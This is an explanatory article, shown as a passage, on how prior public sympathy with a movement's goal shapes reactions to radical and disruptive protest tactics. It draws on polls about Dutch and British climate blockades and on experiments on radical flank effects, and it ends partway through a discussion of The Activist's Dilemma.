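# Prior public sympathy with a movement's goal and how it shapes reactions to radical tactics

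## Radical flanks and public sympathy

Most large protest movements include groups that share a goal but disagree about methods. Some lobby, publish reports and organise marches, while others block roads, occupy buildings or damage property. Social scientists have argued since the 1980s about whether the disruptive groups help or harm the shared cause. A common view is that disruption helps a cause if the public already sympathises with it and hurts the cause otherwise.

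Extinction Rebellion's blockades of the A12 motorway at The Hague show why the matter is hard to settle. The climate group has blocked the road dozens of times since late 2022, demanding an end to government support for fossil fuels, which the cabinet values at roughly €40 to €46 billion a year. By spring 2026 the activists had counted more than 16,000 arrests (DutchNews.nl, 2026). In a poll of the broadcaster RTL's opinion panel, only 11% thought blocking the A12 was a good way to protest, but six in ten wanted the government to stop subsidising the fossil fuel industry (DutchNews.nl, *Extinction Rebellion to block motorway in fossil fuel protest*, 2025).

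Eighteen months earlier, seven in ten had wanted that. The blockades may have reduced support for the goal. But climate change had also fallen from the Dutch public's top three issues in 2020 to tenth place, behind issues such as housing, healthcare, immigration and safety, so support might have dropped even without them. A poll of this kind cannot separate the two explanations because it cannot show what support would have been without the A12 blockades.

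British polls show a similar pattern. In 2021 the group Insulate Britain spent three weeks blocking motorway junctions to demand better-insulated homes. YouGov found that opposition to its actions rose 13 points to 72%, and that 58% of people who ranked the environment as a top issue also opposed them. Yet in later polling, published in ECIU's *MP polling on support for insulation schemes*, 69% of Britons favoured improving insulation. In YouGov's *A majority of the public say this action hinders the climate change cause*, 64% said that such blockades hinder the wider climate movement. But that figure measures beliefs about how other people react, and respondents who expect others to be put off the goal may not have changed their own view of it.

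### The radical flank and its effects

A radical flank is the part of a movement whose tactics or demands are more extreme than those of its main body. A radical flank effect is the change, positive or negative, that it causes in the standing or success of the movement's moderate groups. The idea goes back to the 1980s, when the American sociologist Herbert Haines studied the civil rights movement. In *Black Radicals and the Civil Rights Mainstream, 1954-1970*, Haines concluded that Black radicals had done the movement more good than harm, disputing a common belief that they had set it back by provoking a white backlash. According to Morgan (1990), in *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions*, Haines tested this by looking at the money that civil rights organisations received from outside.

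According to Haines's *Radical Flank Effects*, radicalism is relative and depends on how far outside audiences see a group's objectives, rhetoric and tactics as legitimate. The label can therefore apply to surprising groups. When Social Change Lab, which studies protest, summarised Haines's funding research, it used Martin Luther King's Southern Christian Leadership Conference as its example of a radical organisation and the NAACP as the moderate one.

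Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, describe two competing predictions about how a radical flank affects support for moderate groups. The flank may help by contrast, because a group that only marches looks reasonable next to one that destroys property, and people find it easier to identify with the marchers (to feel similar to them or on the same side). It may instead hurt through guilt by association, if dislike of the radicals spreads to everyone who shares their cause.

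Simpson and colleagues tested this on about 1,100 people, who read descriptions of two animal rights groups. Some participants read that the first group held peaceful marches and teach-ins. Others read that it blocked traffic, doused meat trucks with blood and entrails and in some cases advocated violence. Everyone then read the same description of a second group, which demonstrated peacefully. Radical tactics lowered average support for the first group by about a point (2.99 against 3.94) and raised support for the second by about a quarter of a point (5.25 against 5.01), a small contrast effect. Giving the first group a radical agenda, in this case ending all human use of animals, did not have the same effect on support for the second. The researchers caution that reading about the two groups back to back may favour contrast, and people seldom encounter groups that way outside a laboratory.

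A radical flank can also help a movement by influencing people in power, without changing the public's mind. Reviewing earlier research, Chenoweth and Schock (2015) write that radicals may make moderates seem less threatening to elites, or create a crisis that the authorities resolve in the moderates' favour. They add that most research on positive effects concerns American movements.

### Four outcomes

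Critics often call disruptive protest (nonviolent action that breaks rules or inconveniences people) counterproductive, but the word covers several complaints. Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026), in *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience*, sort these in a two-by-two grid, according to whether a protest affects public opinion or public policy, and whether the effect is on the demand or the movement. They studied Just Stop Oil, a British group that disrupted traffic, museums and sports events from 2022 to 2025 to stop new oil and gas licences. For public reactions, it helps to distinguish four outcomes.

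After a blockade, pollsters usually measure approval of the protesters, and it tends to be low. Only 16% of the British public held a favourable view of Just Stop Oil.

Most research on radical flanks examines their effect on support for moderate groups. Experimenters measure this support by asking people whether they would join a moderate group's protest or donate to the group. Support for moderates can rise while approval of the radicals falls, as it did in the animal rights experiment.

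Support for a movement's goal is distinct from support for its groups, and "backfire" should mean a fall in support for the goal. Dislike of the protesters is poor evidence of this. In the survey in which 16% viewed Just Stop Oil favourably, 82% agreed that climate change is an important issue, and Berglund and colleagues found that climate concern changed very little over the group's three years of protest. Greater support for moderate groups does not show whether support for the goal has changed, either. In Social Change Lab's survey after Just Stop Oil blocked London's M25 motorway, people who had become more aware of the group also became more supportive of the moderate Friends of the Earth, but not of climate policies.

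Salience is how important people think an issue is compared with others. Someone can favour ending fossil fuel subsidies but think nine other issues matter more. Extinction Rebellion's Rozemarijn van 't Einde defended the A12 blockades on roughly these grounds. She told RTL that the aim was "not to be nice or popular but to be effective", and she counted it as a win that politicians now talk about the subject. Press coverage is only a rough guide to salience, because it reflects what editors print rather than what readers care about. The number of British newspaper articles mentioning oil or gas licences rose from 106 in March 2023 to 1,304 that August, following a surge in articles about Just Stop Oil. Berglund and colleagues conclude that the group helped to make the issue salient. This is plausible, but the two main parties were fighting over licences in the same months, which may also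 have increased coverage.

### One hypothesis, two forms

The view that sympathy decides the effect of radical tactics contains two claims, and people tend to slide from one to the other.

The claim about individuals is that they react differently to the same protest depending on their prior sympathy, or how far they agreed with the movement's goal before learning of the protest. Someone who opposed or doubted the goal is called a resistant observer. Researchers test the claim by showing many people the same protest and comparing their reactions.

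One claim is that the same tactic works better for a popular cause than for a contested one, whose goal lacks majority support or splits the public into opposed camps. The relevant measure is public support, the share of a population that favours the goal. Testing this claim requires comparing movements, countries or periods. Berglund and colleagues cite such research on the American ecology, antinuclear and peace movements, which suggests that protest rarely changes policy unless public opinion is favourable and the movement has political allies.

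The claim about causes follows from the claim about persons if sympathisers and opponents each react the same way whatever the cause. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a blockade always raises support for the goal by 2 points among sympathisers and lowers it by 2 points among opponents. If 70% of the public are sympathisers and the rest are opponents, average support rises by 0.8 points. If only 30% are sympathisers, it falls by 0.8 points.

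Now suppose that sympathisers, already convinced, do not move, while opponents move 2 points towards the cause. People still differ in their reactions, but the popular cause gains only 0.6 points and the unpopular one gains 1.4, which reverses the ranking. This case is plausible. *The Radical Flank* (Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier experiments by Eric Shuman and colleagues in which rule-breaking but nonviolent action moved resistant observers towards the movement's goals and had no such effect on sympathisers.

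The reverse inference, from differences between causes to differences between people, also fails. If people take their cue from what they believe most others think, a blockade for a popular cause might raise support among sympathisers and opponents alike, and a blockade for an unpopular one might lower it among both. Reactions would then depend on the cause's popularity and not on a person's own prior sympathy. Statisticians call the mistake of inferring individual behaviour from group averages the ecological fallacy.

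Researchers also have few movements to compare. A comparison of the climate, animal rights and civil rights movements yields three observations, whereas an experiment on individuals yields hundreds. The three movements also differ in period, opponents, press coverage and tactics, as well as in popularity.

### Moderators and interaction tests

A moderator is a variable that changes the size or direction of another variable's effect. If fertiliser raises a crop's yield only in wet years, rainfall moderates the effect of fertiliser. The claim about people is that their prior sympathy with a movement's goal moderates the effect of protest on them.

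It would not be enough to find that sympathisers like the protesters more than opponents do, since they probably liked them more beforehand. The researcher needs to know how much the protest changes each group's answers, and whether those two changes differ. An interaction test does this. In an experiment on radical flanks, let *F* be 1 for participants who read about a radical flank and 0 for the rest, and let *S* be a participant's prior sympathy. The researcher fits the equation

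support = *a* + *bF* + *cS* + *d*(*F* × *S*)

to the answers. The effect of the flank on someone with sympathy *S* is then *b* + *dS*. If *d* is zero, the flank affects everyone equally. The test yields a p-value, the probability of an estimate at least this far from zero if the true *d* were zero, and by convention researchers call a result significant when that probability is below .05.

Dasch and colleagues had 455 people read a newspaper article about a campaign against fracking in Utah's Uintah County. In one version, both of the campaign's groups were peaceful. In another, the smaller group's demonstration turned into a riot, and its members vandalised the mayor's house and destroyed company property. The violent flank raised sympathisers' support for the peaceful main group by about half a point on a seven-point scale (p = .019), but made almost no difference to support among resistant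 participants (p = .899).

Radical flanks had a significant positive effect on moderates among sympathisers but not among resistant participants. This does not show that flanks help moderates among sympathisers only, because the difference between the two groups was not itself significant (interaction p = .107). The estimated difference was *d* = 0.15, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.33, so the true difference could be zero. The estimate for resistant participants was near zero, but its margin of error is wide enough to allow for a real gain.

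In the same experiment, by contrast, the main group lost support when it was itself violent, compared with when it stayed peaceful beside a violent flank. Its support fell by 1.84 points among sympathisers and 0.83 points among resistant participants. Both drops were significant, as was the interaction (p = .001). Prior sympathy therefore did moderate the reaction here, with sympathisers reacting more strongly against violence.

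Testing whether prior sympathy moderates the effect of a radical flank requires a large sample with enough people who have little sympathy for the movement's goal. In a companion study in Britain, only 6.8% of participants scored at or below the midpoint on sympathy, and Dasch and colleagues judged that a sample with so few opponents could not properly test the idea. Kane (2025), in *Replication of The Radical Flank*, repeated that study with 127 Americans, a number chosen to detect the flank's overall effect. That effect was not significant (*d* = 0.29, p = .134), though the estimate was nearly twice the one from the fracking experiment. With so few participants, the result is compatible with anything from no moderation to strong moderation.

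Even a clear interaction between prior sympathy and radical tactics does not show that sympathy causes the difference in reactions. Experimenters can randomly assign which article people read, but not how sympathetic they already are. Sympathisers also tend to differ from opponents in other ways, such as party and choice of newspaper, and any of these might explain the difference.

### Sympathy with a principle or with a demand

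A movement usually makes a specific demand on behalf of a broad cause, and people can support the cause without supporting the demand. In Britain, 82% of people called climate change an important issue, as did 74% of those who had voted Conservative in 2019. Just Stop Oil's narrower demand, an end to new oil and gas licences, was more contested. Polling published by the University of Bristol found that 49% of Labour voters favoured a ban on new North Sea developments and 26% opposed it, while 63% of Conservative voters were opposed.

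Opinion on the demand was also less stable. In May 2023, more Britons supported a ban on new licences than opposed it. By July, with the parties on opposite sides, opponents outnumbered supporters, but by February 2025 supporters were again the larger group. Worry about climate change stayed high throughout. Berglund and colleagues attribute the temporary shift mainly to Conservative voters following their government's arguments.

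Whether a person counts as a sympathiser can depend on whether a researcher measures general concern or support for a specific demand. Dasch and colleagues used general statements, such as that over-consumption poses a serious risk to life on earth, although the campaign in their article wanted a ban on fracking in one county. Someone in the gas industry who agreed with every statement would have counted as a sympathiser. The A12 blockades raise the same difficulty. The economics journal ESB pointed out that the Dutch parliament extended a temporary cut in fuel duty by a year while activists were blocking the road every day. Six in ten Dutch people may want fossil fuel subsidies to end, but not all of them necessarily want to pay more for petrol.

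## Why existing support might change the effect

Someone who wants fossil fuel subsidies to end may still be furious with activists who block the road home. If disruption helps popular causes, people like this must keep supporting the goal despite their anger, or support it more strongly. Some theories explain why they would. Others imply that popular causes have little to gain from disruption, or that it works mainly on people who oppose the goal.

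### Judging the goal apart from the tactics

People who already agree with a movement have their own reasons, which a traffic jam doesn't change. A motorist who thinks British homes waste too much heat can decide that Insulate Britain is a nuisance and still think the homes need insulation. Someone who has never thought about insulation has less to go on and may judge the idea by the people promoting it. If this argument, called goal-tactic separation, is right, a blockade should make the protesters less popular with nearly everyone but lower support for the goal mainly among people who were undecided or opposed.

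Engler and Engler, in *How to make sure your disruptive protest helps your cause*, advise activists that people who sympathise with a movement's demand will probably side with it even if they dislike its tactics. They think sympathy with the specific demand matters, not sympathy with the broad issue. They point out that Gandhi campaigned against the British salt tax because Indians who disagreed about independence could agree on opposing it. If they are right, organisers can partly choose how popular their cause is, because a movement with an unpopular aim can focus its disruption on a popular demand.

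Climate action may be less vulnerable than other causes to backlash against radical tactics. Vote Earth Now's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* quotes a researcher, Nylund, who says that disruptive tactics reduce support for the activists but not for climate action. Nylund suggests that so many people now see climate change as urgent that their support is hard to weaken. Nylund also suggests a second explanation, which doesn't depend on the cause's popularity: the public may distinguish more clearly between activists and cause on climate than on other issues.

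The main evidence against the idea that people judge a movement's goal separately from its tactics comes from *The Activist's Dilemma* (Feinberg and colleagues, 2020). In five of its six experiments, people who disliked a movement's extreme tactics also became less supportive of its central cause, largely regardless of their earlier views. If that is typical, agreeing with a movement beforehand does little to prevent this loss of support.

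### Reminding people of what they think

People hold opinions on many policies that they rarely think about. A protest on the news can bring one of those policies to mind without giving anyone a new argument for it. Supporters may then start to treat it as a priority, while opponents are reminded that they oppose it. The protest makes existing opinions matter more without changing anyone's position. If disruption works this way, it should benefit a cause that 70% of people favour and harm one that only 30% favour.

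Protest can make an issue much more salient. In 2006, immigrants' rights groups held mass marches across the United States. *Review of Impacts of Climate and Environmental Protest* (2026), a survey of research published by Climate Emergency Fund, which funds climate activism, reports that the marches raised the share of Latinos who named immigration as their community's most important problem by 17 to 21 percentage points. Since these were marches rather than blockades, a movement does not always have to break rules to get this kind of attention.

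Hayward (2020), in *Disruption*, argues that privileged people often avoid learning things that it suits them not to know (motivated ignorance). Disruption makes this harder by bringing a hidden conflict into the open and forcing people to take sides. It also puts the issue on the political agenda, where people with little power can negotiate with those who have more. Hayward thinks this can work even if the public never comes to sympathise, so an unpopular cause could benefit too. If disruption only reminded people of the issue, an unpopular cause could not benefit, because most of those who took sides would oppose it.

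### A gap between opinion and policy

A government can ignore a majority for years if few voters care enough about the issue to punish it. Suppose 60% of voters want a policy that the government has not adopted. A wave of protest puts the issue in the news, and politicians notice that most voters disagree with them. They now have a reason to act before the next election, even if the protest has not changed any voter's mind. If only 30% want the policy, the same protest shows politicians that they already agree with the majority, so they can keep their position. This argument compares causes with more or less public support, not individuals with more or less sympathy. If it is right, protest and public support together should change policy more than either does alone.

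Sociologist Jon Agnone found that public opinion had little effect by itself on American environmental law, and that politicians responded to it only when protests drew their attention to it. University of Washington's *Research shows protests get action on the environment* (2004) describes his analysis of 406 environmental bills that Congress passed between 1960 and 1994. Each protest in a given year raised the number of bills passed by about 2.2%. According to Climate Emergency Fund, the version Agnone published in 2007, which ran to 1998, put the figure at 1.2%. Other influences were much larger. For example, a bill was more than 200% more likely to pass in a congressional election year. Agnone counted marches, sit-ins and boycotts together as protest, so the result does not show whether breaking rules makes protest more effective.

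Giugni (2007), in *Useless Protest?*, describes three ways protest might change policy. In the direct-effect model, protest works without outside help. In the indirect-effect model, it first wins over the public or political allies, who then bring about the change. In the joint-effect model, protest works only if the public or political allies are favourable at the time. This last model is close to the common view about popular causes, because it treats public support as something a movement must already have.

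Giugni compared American ecology, antinuclear and peace protests between 1975 and 1995 with government spending in each area. The results favoured the joint-effect model, though the movements had little or no effect on spending. Giugni had expected the ecology movement to have the easiest task, because people broadly agree on many environmental questions and the movement seldom threatens what governments see as core national interests. The peace movement challenges defence and foreign policy, where governments have more at stake and less freedom to act. Movements with popular goals may therefore succeed more often partly because they demand less of governments, which would make public support look more useful to protesters than it is.

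A larger study, *The public, the protester, and the bill* (Bernardi, Bischof and Wouters, 2020), covered Germany, Spain, Britain and the United States over periods between 1974 and 2011. It compared the share of new laws on each topic with the number of protests about it and with polls on the most important problem facing the country. Legislators gave a larger share of new laws to topics that more people considered important. Protest had no direct effect overall, and it strengthened the effect of public priorities only on a few domestic issues, such as education, housing and unemployment. This counts against the idea that protest generally makes politicians more responsive to the public. The study is a weaker test of the gap between opinion and policy, because the polls recorded which problems people thought were important but not what they wanted done about them.

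Politicians also may not need a sympathetic public, or sympathies of their own, before a protest affects them. Giugni cites a 1978 study by Schumaker in which disruptive tactics worked better when the conflict stayed between the protesters and their target, and worse once the public became involved. In a Belgian experiment that Climate Emergency Fund describes, politicians who read invented news stories about protests moved towards the protesters' position by similar amounts whatever their initial political alignment.

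### Little to gain and more to lose

When most people already support a cause, fewer are left to win over. If 80% favour a goal, a protest can add at most 20 percentage points, and the remaining fifth probably includes the goal's firmest opponents. The same limit applies to individuals who rate their support on a scale. Someone who starts at 6.5 out of 7 can rise by half a point but fall by 5.5. According to this ceiling argument, disruption adds little support for a popular goal even when everyone reacts well to it.

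Climate Emergency Fund reports two findings consistent with a ceiling effect. German research by Brehm and Gruhl found that concern about climate change rose slightly after climate protests, mainly because people who had been unconcerned became concerned. And as Latinos saw more of the 2006 marches near their homes, support for legalising undocumented immigrants grew most among those who had been least likely to favour it. Neither finding proves that a ceiling was responsible, because protest may simply be more persuasive to people who have not made up their minds.

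The ceiling also applies only to agreement with the goal. Many people who fully agree with a movement have never marched or donated, so they could still do much more. Shuman, Goldenberg and colleagues (2023) argue in *When Are Social Protests Effective?* that sympathisers mostly back a movement's policies already and that the useful thing for the movement is to get them to join.

People tend to join groups they identify with. Dasch and colleagues expected tactics to affect sympathisers more than opponents. They reasoned that opponents would not join a protest whatever its tactics, and that sympathisers, who share the protesters' opinions, are more likely to identify with them in the first place and so have more identification to lose. In the fracking experiment, sympathisers' support for the main group fell by more than twice as much as opponents' support when the group turned violent.

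Together, the ceiling and identification arguments suggest that a popular movement has more to lose than to gain from radical tactics. Its supporters already agree with it about as much as they can, but they may stop wanting to be associated with it. The loss is smaller if the contrast effect leads them to join a moderate group instead of leaving the movement altogether. Sympathisers who give up on a group may also still support its goal. Feinberg and colleagues think that lost identification reduces support for the cause too, but according to the goal-tactic argument it should not.

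### Constructive disruption

Eric Shuman and other social psychologists have proposed that opponents are the people disruption is most likely to shift, whereas in the arguments so far it puts them off or leaves them unmoved. *Disrupting the System Constructively* (Shuman, Saguy and colleagues, 2021) calls this theory constructive disruption, meaning a balance between disruption, which pressures people to respond, and apparent constructive intentions, which make them more likely to respond with a concession.

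On this reasoning, people who oppose a movement's goal have little reason to change anything, so the easiest response to a peaceful march is to ignore it. A strike or a blockade is harder to ignore, and opponents want it to stop, so they can support either a concession or a crackdown. If they believe that the protesters would go home once their demands were met, a concession looks like a way to restore order. If the protesters seem bent on doing harm, a concession looks pointless or dangerous, and opponents are more likely to call for the police.

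According to the theory, nonviolent rule-breaking can apply pressure and still seem constructive, whereas peaceful marches apply little pressure and riots seldom seem constructive. The theory therefore predicts that such rule-breaking will move resistant observers but not sympathisers, who already favour the concessions. Shuman's experiments found this pattern, which is the reverse of the common view.

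Someone who thinks a movement's demand is mistaken might still prefer granting it to another month of roadblocks. That support could disappear once the roadblocks end, although the movement may have won its law by then. A rise in support for a concession is therefore weaker evidence of persuasion than a rise in agreement with the goal, even when both appear in a survey as support for the same policy.

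The theory was designed for conflicts in which a disadvantaged group seeks concessions from an advantaged one, so it is less clear how it applies to a cause such as climate change. The drivers stuck on the A12 cannot end fossil fuel subsidies, and some of them would pay more for petrol if the subsidies ended. The theory also seems to apply only when somebody can grant the demand fairly soon, since otherwise protesters cannot credibly promise to stop. *Revisiting constructive disruption* (2025) extends the theory to movements that form around an issue.

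Strong opponents may not be persuadable, whatever tactics a movement uses. In *Evidence for the Effectiveness of Large-Scale Disruptive Protests*, Shuman, Cohen-Eick and colleagues (2026) found that during the 2023 protests against judicial reform in Israel, greater disruption was associated with more support for compromise among weak opponents of the movement but not among strong ones. Sympathisers also took part more as the protests became more disruptive, which counts against the idea that rule-breaking drives them away.

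### Action, audience and outcome

Some of these theories conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different people and outcomes. Shuman and colleagues suggest in their 2023 review that a claim about whether protest works should specify the type of action, the audience and the outcome.

One scheme sorts protest actions by whether they break social norms and whether they are violent. Marches and petitions are normative and nonviolent. Sit-ins, strikes and roadblocks, usually called disruptive protest, are nonnormative but nonviolent. Riots and property destruction both count as violent, so the scheme does not distinguish a smashed window from an assault. Movements with a radical flank form another category because they combine peaceful and violent groups.

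The audience either sympathizes with the change the protesters want or resists it. Researchers often use political ideology as a proxy for this attitude, assuming that conservatives resist change more. The large share of Conservative voters in Britain who call climate change important suggests that ideology is a rough proxy.

The framework groups outcomes into mobilisation and policy change, with no separate category for salience. Mobilisation covers support for the protesters and willingness to join them. Policy change covers public support for the policy and its adoption. Both categories are broad. For example, if a blockade persuaded the public to want a law that parliament never passed, the framework would put both the gain in support and the failure to pass the law under policy change.

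Using this framework, Shuman and colleagues conclude that peaceful, rule-abiding protest is best at mobilising sympathisers, while disruptive protest is better at winning support for policy change from resistant people. Sympathisers identify more easily with law-abiding protesters, and joining a legal march carries little risk that they will be arrested or that their friends will think them extremists. The researchers suggest that radical flanks might help with both audiences if the flank applies the pressure and the moderates look like people one can negotiate with.

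The review's conclusions are provisional because few of its studies measured both mobilisation and policy support, and most were done in Western democracies. Some of the studies found that people reacted similarly regardless of their ideology.

One study in the review also suggests that a person's own sympathy and the sympathy of those around them can have opposite effects. After the Black Lives Matter protests of 2020, conservatives who lived near a mixture of peaceful and violent protest were more supportive of the movement's policy goals, but only in relatively liberal counties. Constructive disruption predicts this movement towards the cause among resistant people, while the common view predicts that support will grow where the cause is already popular.

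### A worked example

Engler and Engler tell organisers to make sure that a protest wins over more people than it turns away. To see at what level of public support that happens, let *s* be the share of the public who are sympathisers, *a* the average change in their support for the goal, and *b* the average change among everyone else. Then

net change = *s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × *b*

The following figures are invented, and the changes are in points on a 100-point scale. Suppose a blockade reminds sympathisers of what they believe and annoys everyone else, so that *a* = +2 and *b* = −3. The net change is 5*s* − 3, which is positive only if *s* is above 0.6. If the blockade instead embarrasses sympathisers slightly but persuades others that a concession is worth making, so that *a* = −1 and *b* = +2, the net change is 2 − 3*s*, which is positive only if *s* is below about 0.67.

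| Invented reactions | Net change at *s* = 0.3 | Net change at *s* = 0.7 | Disruption pays if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathisers +2, others −3 | −1.5 | +0.5 | *s* is above 0.6 |
| Sympathisers −1, others +2 | +1.1 | −0.1 | *s* is below 0.67 |

The same level of public support is thus a reason for disruption in one case and against it in the other, depending on how each group reacts. If disruption makes sympathisers more supportive and others less so, it helps the cause above some level of existing support. If it has the opposite effect on each group, it helps below some level. If both groups move in the same direction, there is no such level, and the blockade either helps every cause or hurts every cause, however popular.

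The break-even point depends on the sizes of the reactions and can be far from half. If sympathisers gain 1 point and others lose 3, disruption helps only above 75% support, so even a cause with 70% support loses 0.2 points. Near the break-even point, small changes in the reactions can reverse the result. In the table's second row, the popular cause loses 0.1 points, but if sympathisers lost 0.8 points instead of 1, it would gain 0.04.

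The model uses the same *a* and *b* for every cause, but they probably differ. An unpopular cause may face more committed opponents, and the Israeli results suggest these opponents will not change their views. Suppose half the opponents in the second case are committed and do not react at all. Then *b* falls from 2 to 1, and the gain at *s* = 0.3 shrinks from 1.1 points to 0.4.

The calculation also leaves out salience. A blockade could leave average support unchanged while moving the issue from tenth to third on the public's list of concerns, and most organisers would welcome that. It also omits intensity, which is how strongly people hold their views and how much they will do about them. The average may not change when a sympathiser starts giving money every month or an opponent decides to vote on this issue alone. Nor does the calculation include politicians, who may change a policy because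 of the cost of the disruption, even while public support for the change is falling.

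## Studies of how sympathisers and opponents react

Researchers who study how prior sympathy changes reactions to protest usually have people read an invented news story about a movement. The results differ, partly because some stories describe riots and others describe blockades. The results also depend on whether researchers ask readers if they agree with the goal or if they would join the protesters.

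### A violent flank beside a peaceful group

Dasch and colleagues ran two such experiments, one in Britain and one on fracking in the United States. Both used a newspaper article about a larger main group and a smaller second group. In one version both groups were peaceful, in another both were violent, and in a third the main group was peaceful and the second was a violent flank. The researchers described the peaceful main group in the same words whether the second group was peaceful or violent, so if readers supported it more beside a violent group, the contrast had to be the reason. They also kept the description of the violent flank the same beside a peaceful main group and a violent one, which allowed the same check.

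Participants rated on a seven-point scale how willing they were to join a group's protests, give it money or share its posts. This measure of support did not cover agreement with the movement's goal.

In one study, 485 British participants read about two campus groups protesting against a fictional university that had cut the environmentally friendly food at its catered events. The main group, PlanetVeg, held a peaceful demonstration and emailed staff and students. The second group, SuperGreens, was described as either peaceful or violent. In the violent version, it harassed people who showed no interest in its petition, and a security guard was injured at its demonstration. Support for PlanetVeg averaged 4.12 when SuperGreens was violent and 3.36 when it was peaceful (p < .001). The contrast with a peaceful group did not significantly reduce support for SuperGreens (p = .140).

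This experiment had too few opponents to test whether they react differently from sympathisers. Conservatives made up nearly half the sample, but even if every low scorer was a conservative, about 86% of conservatives scored above the midpoint for sympathy.

In the fracking experiment, which had many more sceptics, the contrast between peaceful and violent groups mainly reduced support for the violent flank. Average support for that flank was 1.91 beside a peaceful main group and 2.70 beside a violent one (p < .001). Average support for the peaceful main group was 3.56 without a violent flank and 3.83 with one, but this difference was not significant (p = .156). The increase was significant only among sympathisers, at half a point, and it did not differ significantly from the near-zero effect among resistant participants.

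Sympathisers' support for the radical flank was 0.88 points lower when the main group was peaceful than when it was violent, while resistant participants' support was 0.45 points lower. The difference between sympathisers and resistant participants was again in the predicted direction but not statistically significant (p = .150).

The paper nevertheless reports that reactions depended on prior sympathy. The clearest evidence comes from comparisons in which a group's own tactics changed. For example, when the second group was a violent flank instead of a peaceful group, it lost 2.18 points among sympathisers and 1.16 among resistant participants (interaction p = .001). Sympathisers therefore reacted more strongly to violence, at least in points on the scale. It remains uncertain whether they also reacted more strongly to the contrast between two groups.

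The study measured prior sympathy with questions about environmental attitudes. Participants appear to have answered these after reading the article, which could have influenced their answers. Average sympathy did not differ significantly between the three versions of the article (p = .219), so any influence was probably small. Sympathy was also correlated with age, so age might explain some of the differences.

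It is unclear why the contrast helped the moderates in one experiment and hurt the radicals in the other. One possible reason, according to Dasch and colleagues, is that only the fracking article mentioned that the two groups had once been a single group and had split over tactics. When the researchers adjusted the ratings of each group for the ratings of the other, both effects appeared in both experiments. This adjustment removes the effect of a participant's general warmth towards protesters, but it can bias the result because the article may also have changed the ratings used to make the adjustment.

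### Why opponents have little support to withdraw

Opponents who already give the lowest possible answer to a survey question cannot give a lower one after reading about a riot. This floor effect is the counterpart of the ceiling effect that limits gains among sympathisers. It matters most when researchers ask about joining or donating, because opponents seldom intend to do either.

The table below shows the average answers implied by the regression coefficients that Dasch and colleagues published for the fracking experiment. "Resistant" means people one standard deviation below average sympathy, who scored about 3.4 out of 7 and were closer to mild doubters than to committed opponents. Sympathisers, one standard deviation above average, scored about 6.7.

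| Group rated, and the group beside it | Support among resistant participants | Support among sympathisers |
|---|---|---|
| Peaceful main group, peaceful second group | 2.6 | 4.7 |
| Peaceful main group, violent flank | 2.6 | 5.2 |
| Violent main group, violent second group | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Violent second group, violent main group | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| Violent flank, peaceful main group | 1.4 | 2.6 |

When the second group was violent, support among resistant participants was 0.83 points lower if the main group was also violent than if it was peaceful. Their support could have fallen only 1.6 points before reaching the bottom of the scale, so this was about 52% of the possible drop. Sympathisers' support was 1.84 points lower, out of a possible 4.2, or about 44%. Sympathisers therefore reacted more than twice as strongly in points but slightly less strongly in proportion, so the significant interaction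 may partly reflect their higher starting level of support.

The better comparison depends on the question. Comparing changes in points is more useful for a movement that needs volunteers and money, because sympathisers provide them. It may mislead a psychologist who wants to know whom the violence offended more, because opponents' ratings have little room to fall.

Resistant participants rated their support for the peaceful main group at about 2.6 out of 7, which left plenty of room for an increase. As the researchers had expected, their support was no higher when the group had a violent flank.

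Opponents can become more hostile to a movement in ways that questions about joining it do not measure. They might vote for a harsher protest law or donate to groups that oppose the movement. Their opinion of the goal can also shift more than their willingness to join, because many people who would never march for a policy are only mildly against it. So even if opponents' willingness to help barely changes after a protest, their opinions may still have changed.

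### Identification with the protesters

Dasch and colleagues thought that tactics change support by changing how much people identify with the protesters, which they measured with statements such as "I feel similar to the protesters". They tested this with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much the article changed identification and how strongly identification then predicted support. Multiplying the two gives the part of the effect that could have passed through identification.

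In the British experiment, participants identified more with PlanetVeg when SuperGreens was violent, by about 0.3 standard deviations (p = .007). This stronger identification accounted for about 0.35 of the 0.76 points of extra support. In the fracking experiment, the contrast reduced identification with the violent flank by 1.06 points among sympathisers and 0.42 among resistant participants. The difference between the two groups only just met the conventional threshold for significance (p = .050), as did the test of whether sympathy changed the part of the effect that ran through identification (p = .049). Two borderline results are weak evidence in a paper with so many tests. The effect of a violent flank on identification with the peaceful main group did not differ significantly by sympathy (p = .253).

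Simpson and colleagues tested whether a radical group makes a moderate one look less radical by contrast, so that people identify with the moderate group more and therefore support it more. In addition to their animal rights experiment, they ran one in which about 1,650 people read about two climate groups. In the radical version, the first group damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. The second group lobbied and demonstrated peacefully. On a 100-point scale, the first group's radical tactics raised identification with the second from 53.8 to 59.0, support for it from 69.3 to 73.2, and willingness to act for it from 48.9 to 53.1. Whether the first group wanted to end fossil fuel use within a year or phase it out over 15 years did not significantly affect any of these results.

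Participants who read about the violent group also expected the public to be more supportive of the peaceful one. This belief explained the increase in support about as well as identification did, although identification better explained willingness to act. If people take cues from what they think others support, a radical flank could help moderates even among those with little sympathy of their own. But people tend to assume that others share their opinions, so liking the peaceful group may have produced the belief.

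None of these experiments changed identification directly, so people may feel similar to protesters because they already support them. In both experiments by Dasch and colleagues, identification with a group and support for it correlated at about .8, so the two sets of questions may largely have measured a single attitude. Simpson and colleagues cite a study that followed people over time and found influence in both directions, but more strongly from identification to support. This is some evidence that identification leads to support, but not enough to settle the question.

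### Losses regardless of prior views

*The Activist's Dilemma*, by Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, found that extreme tactics usually reduced support for the cause, whatever people's earlier views. This is the strongest experimental evidence against the idea that prior sympathy protects a movement from losing support. The researchers counted a protest as extreme if people saw it as harmful to others, highly disruptive or both.

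The researchers recruited Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. According to Stanford Social Innovation Review, they took account of participants' politics, race and existing attitudes to the cause, and asked whether they would join the movement at a future event. Dolan (2020) reports in *New psychology research finds extreme protest actions reduce popular support* that the six experiments had 3,399 participants in total. The movements came from both left and right and included animal rights, Black Lives Matter, opposition to abortion and campaigns for and against gun control.

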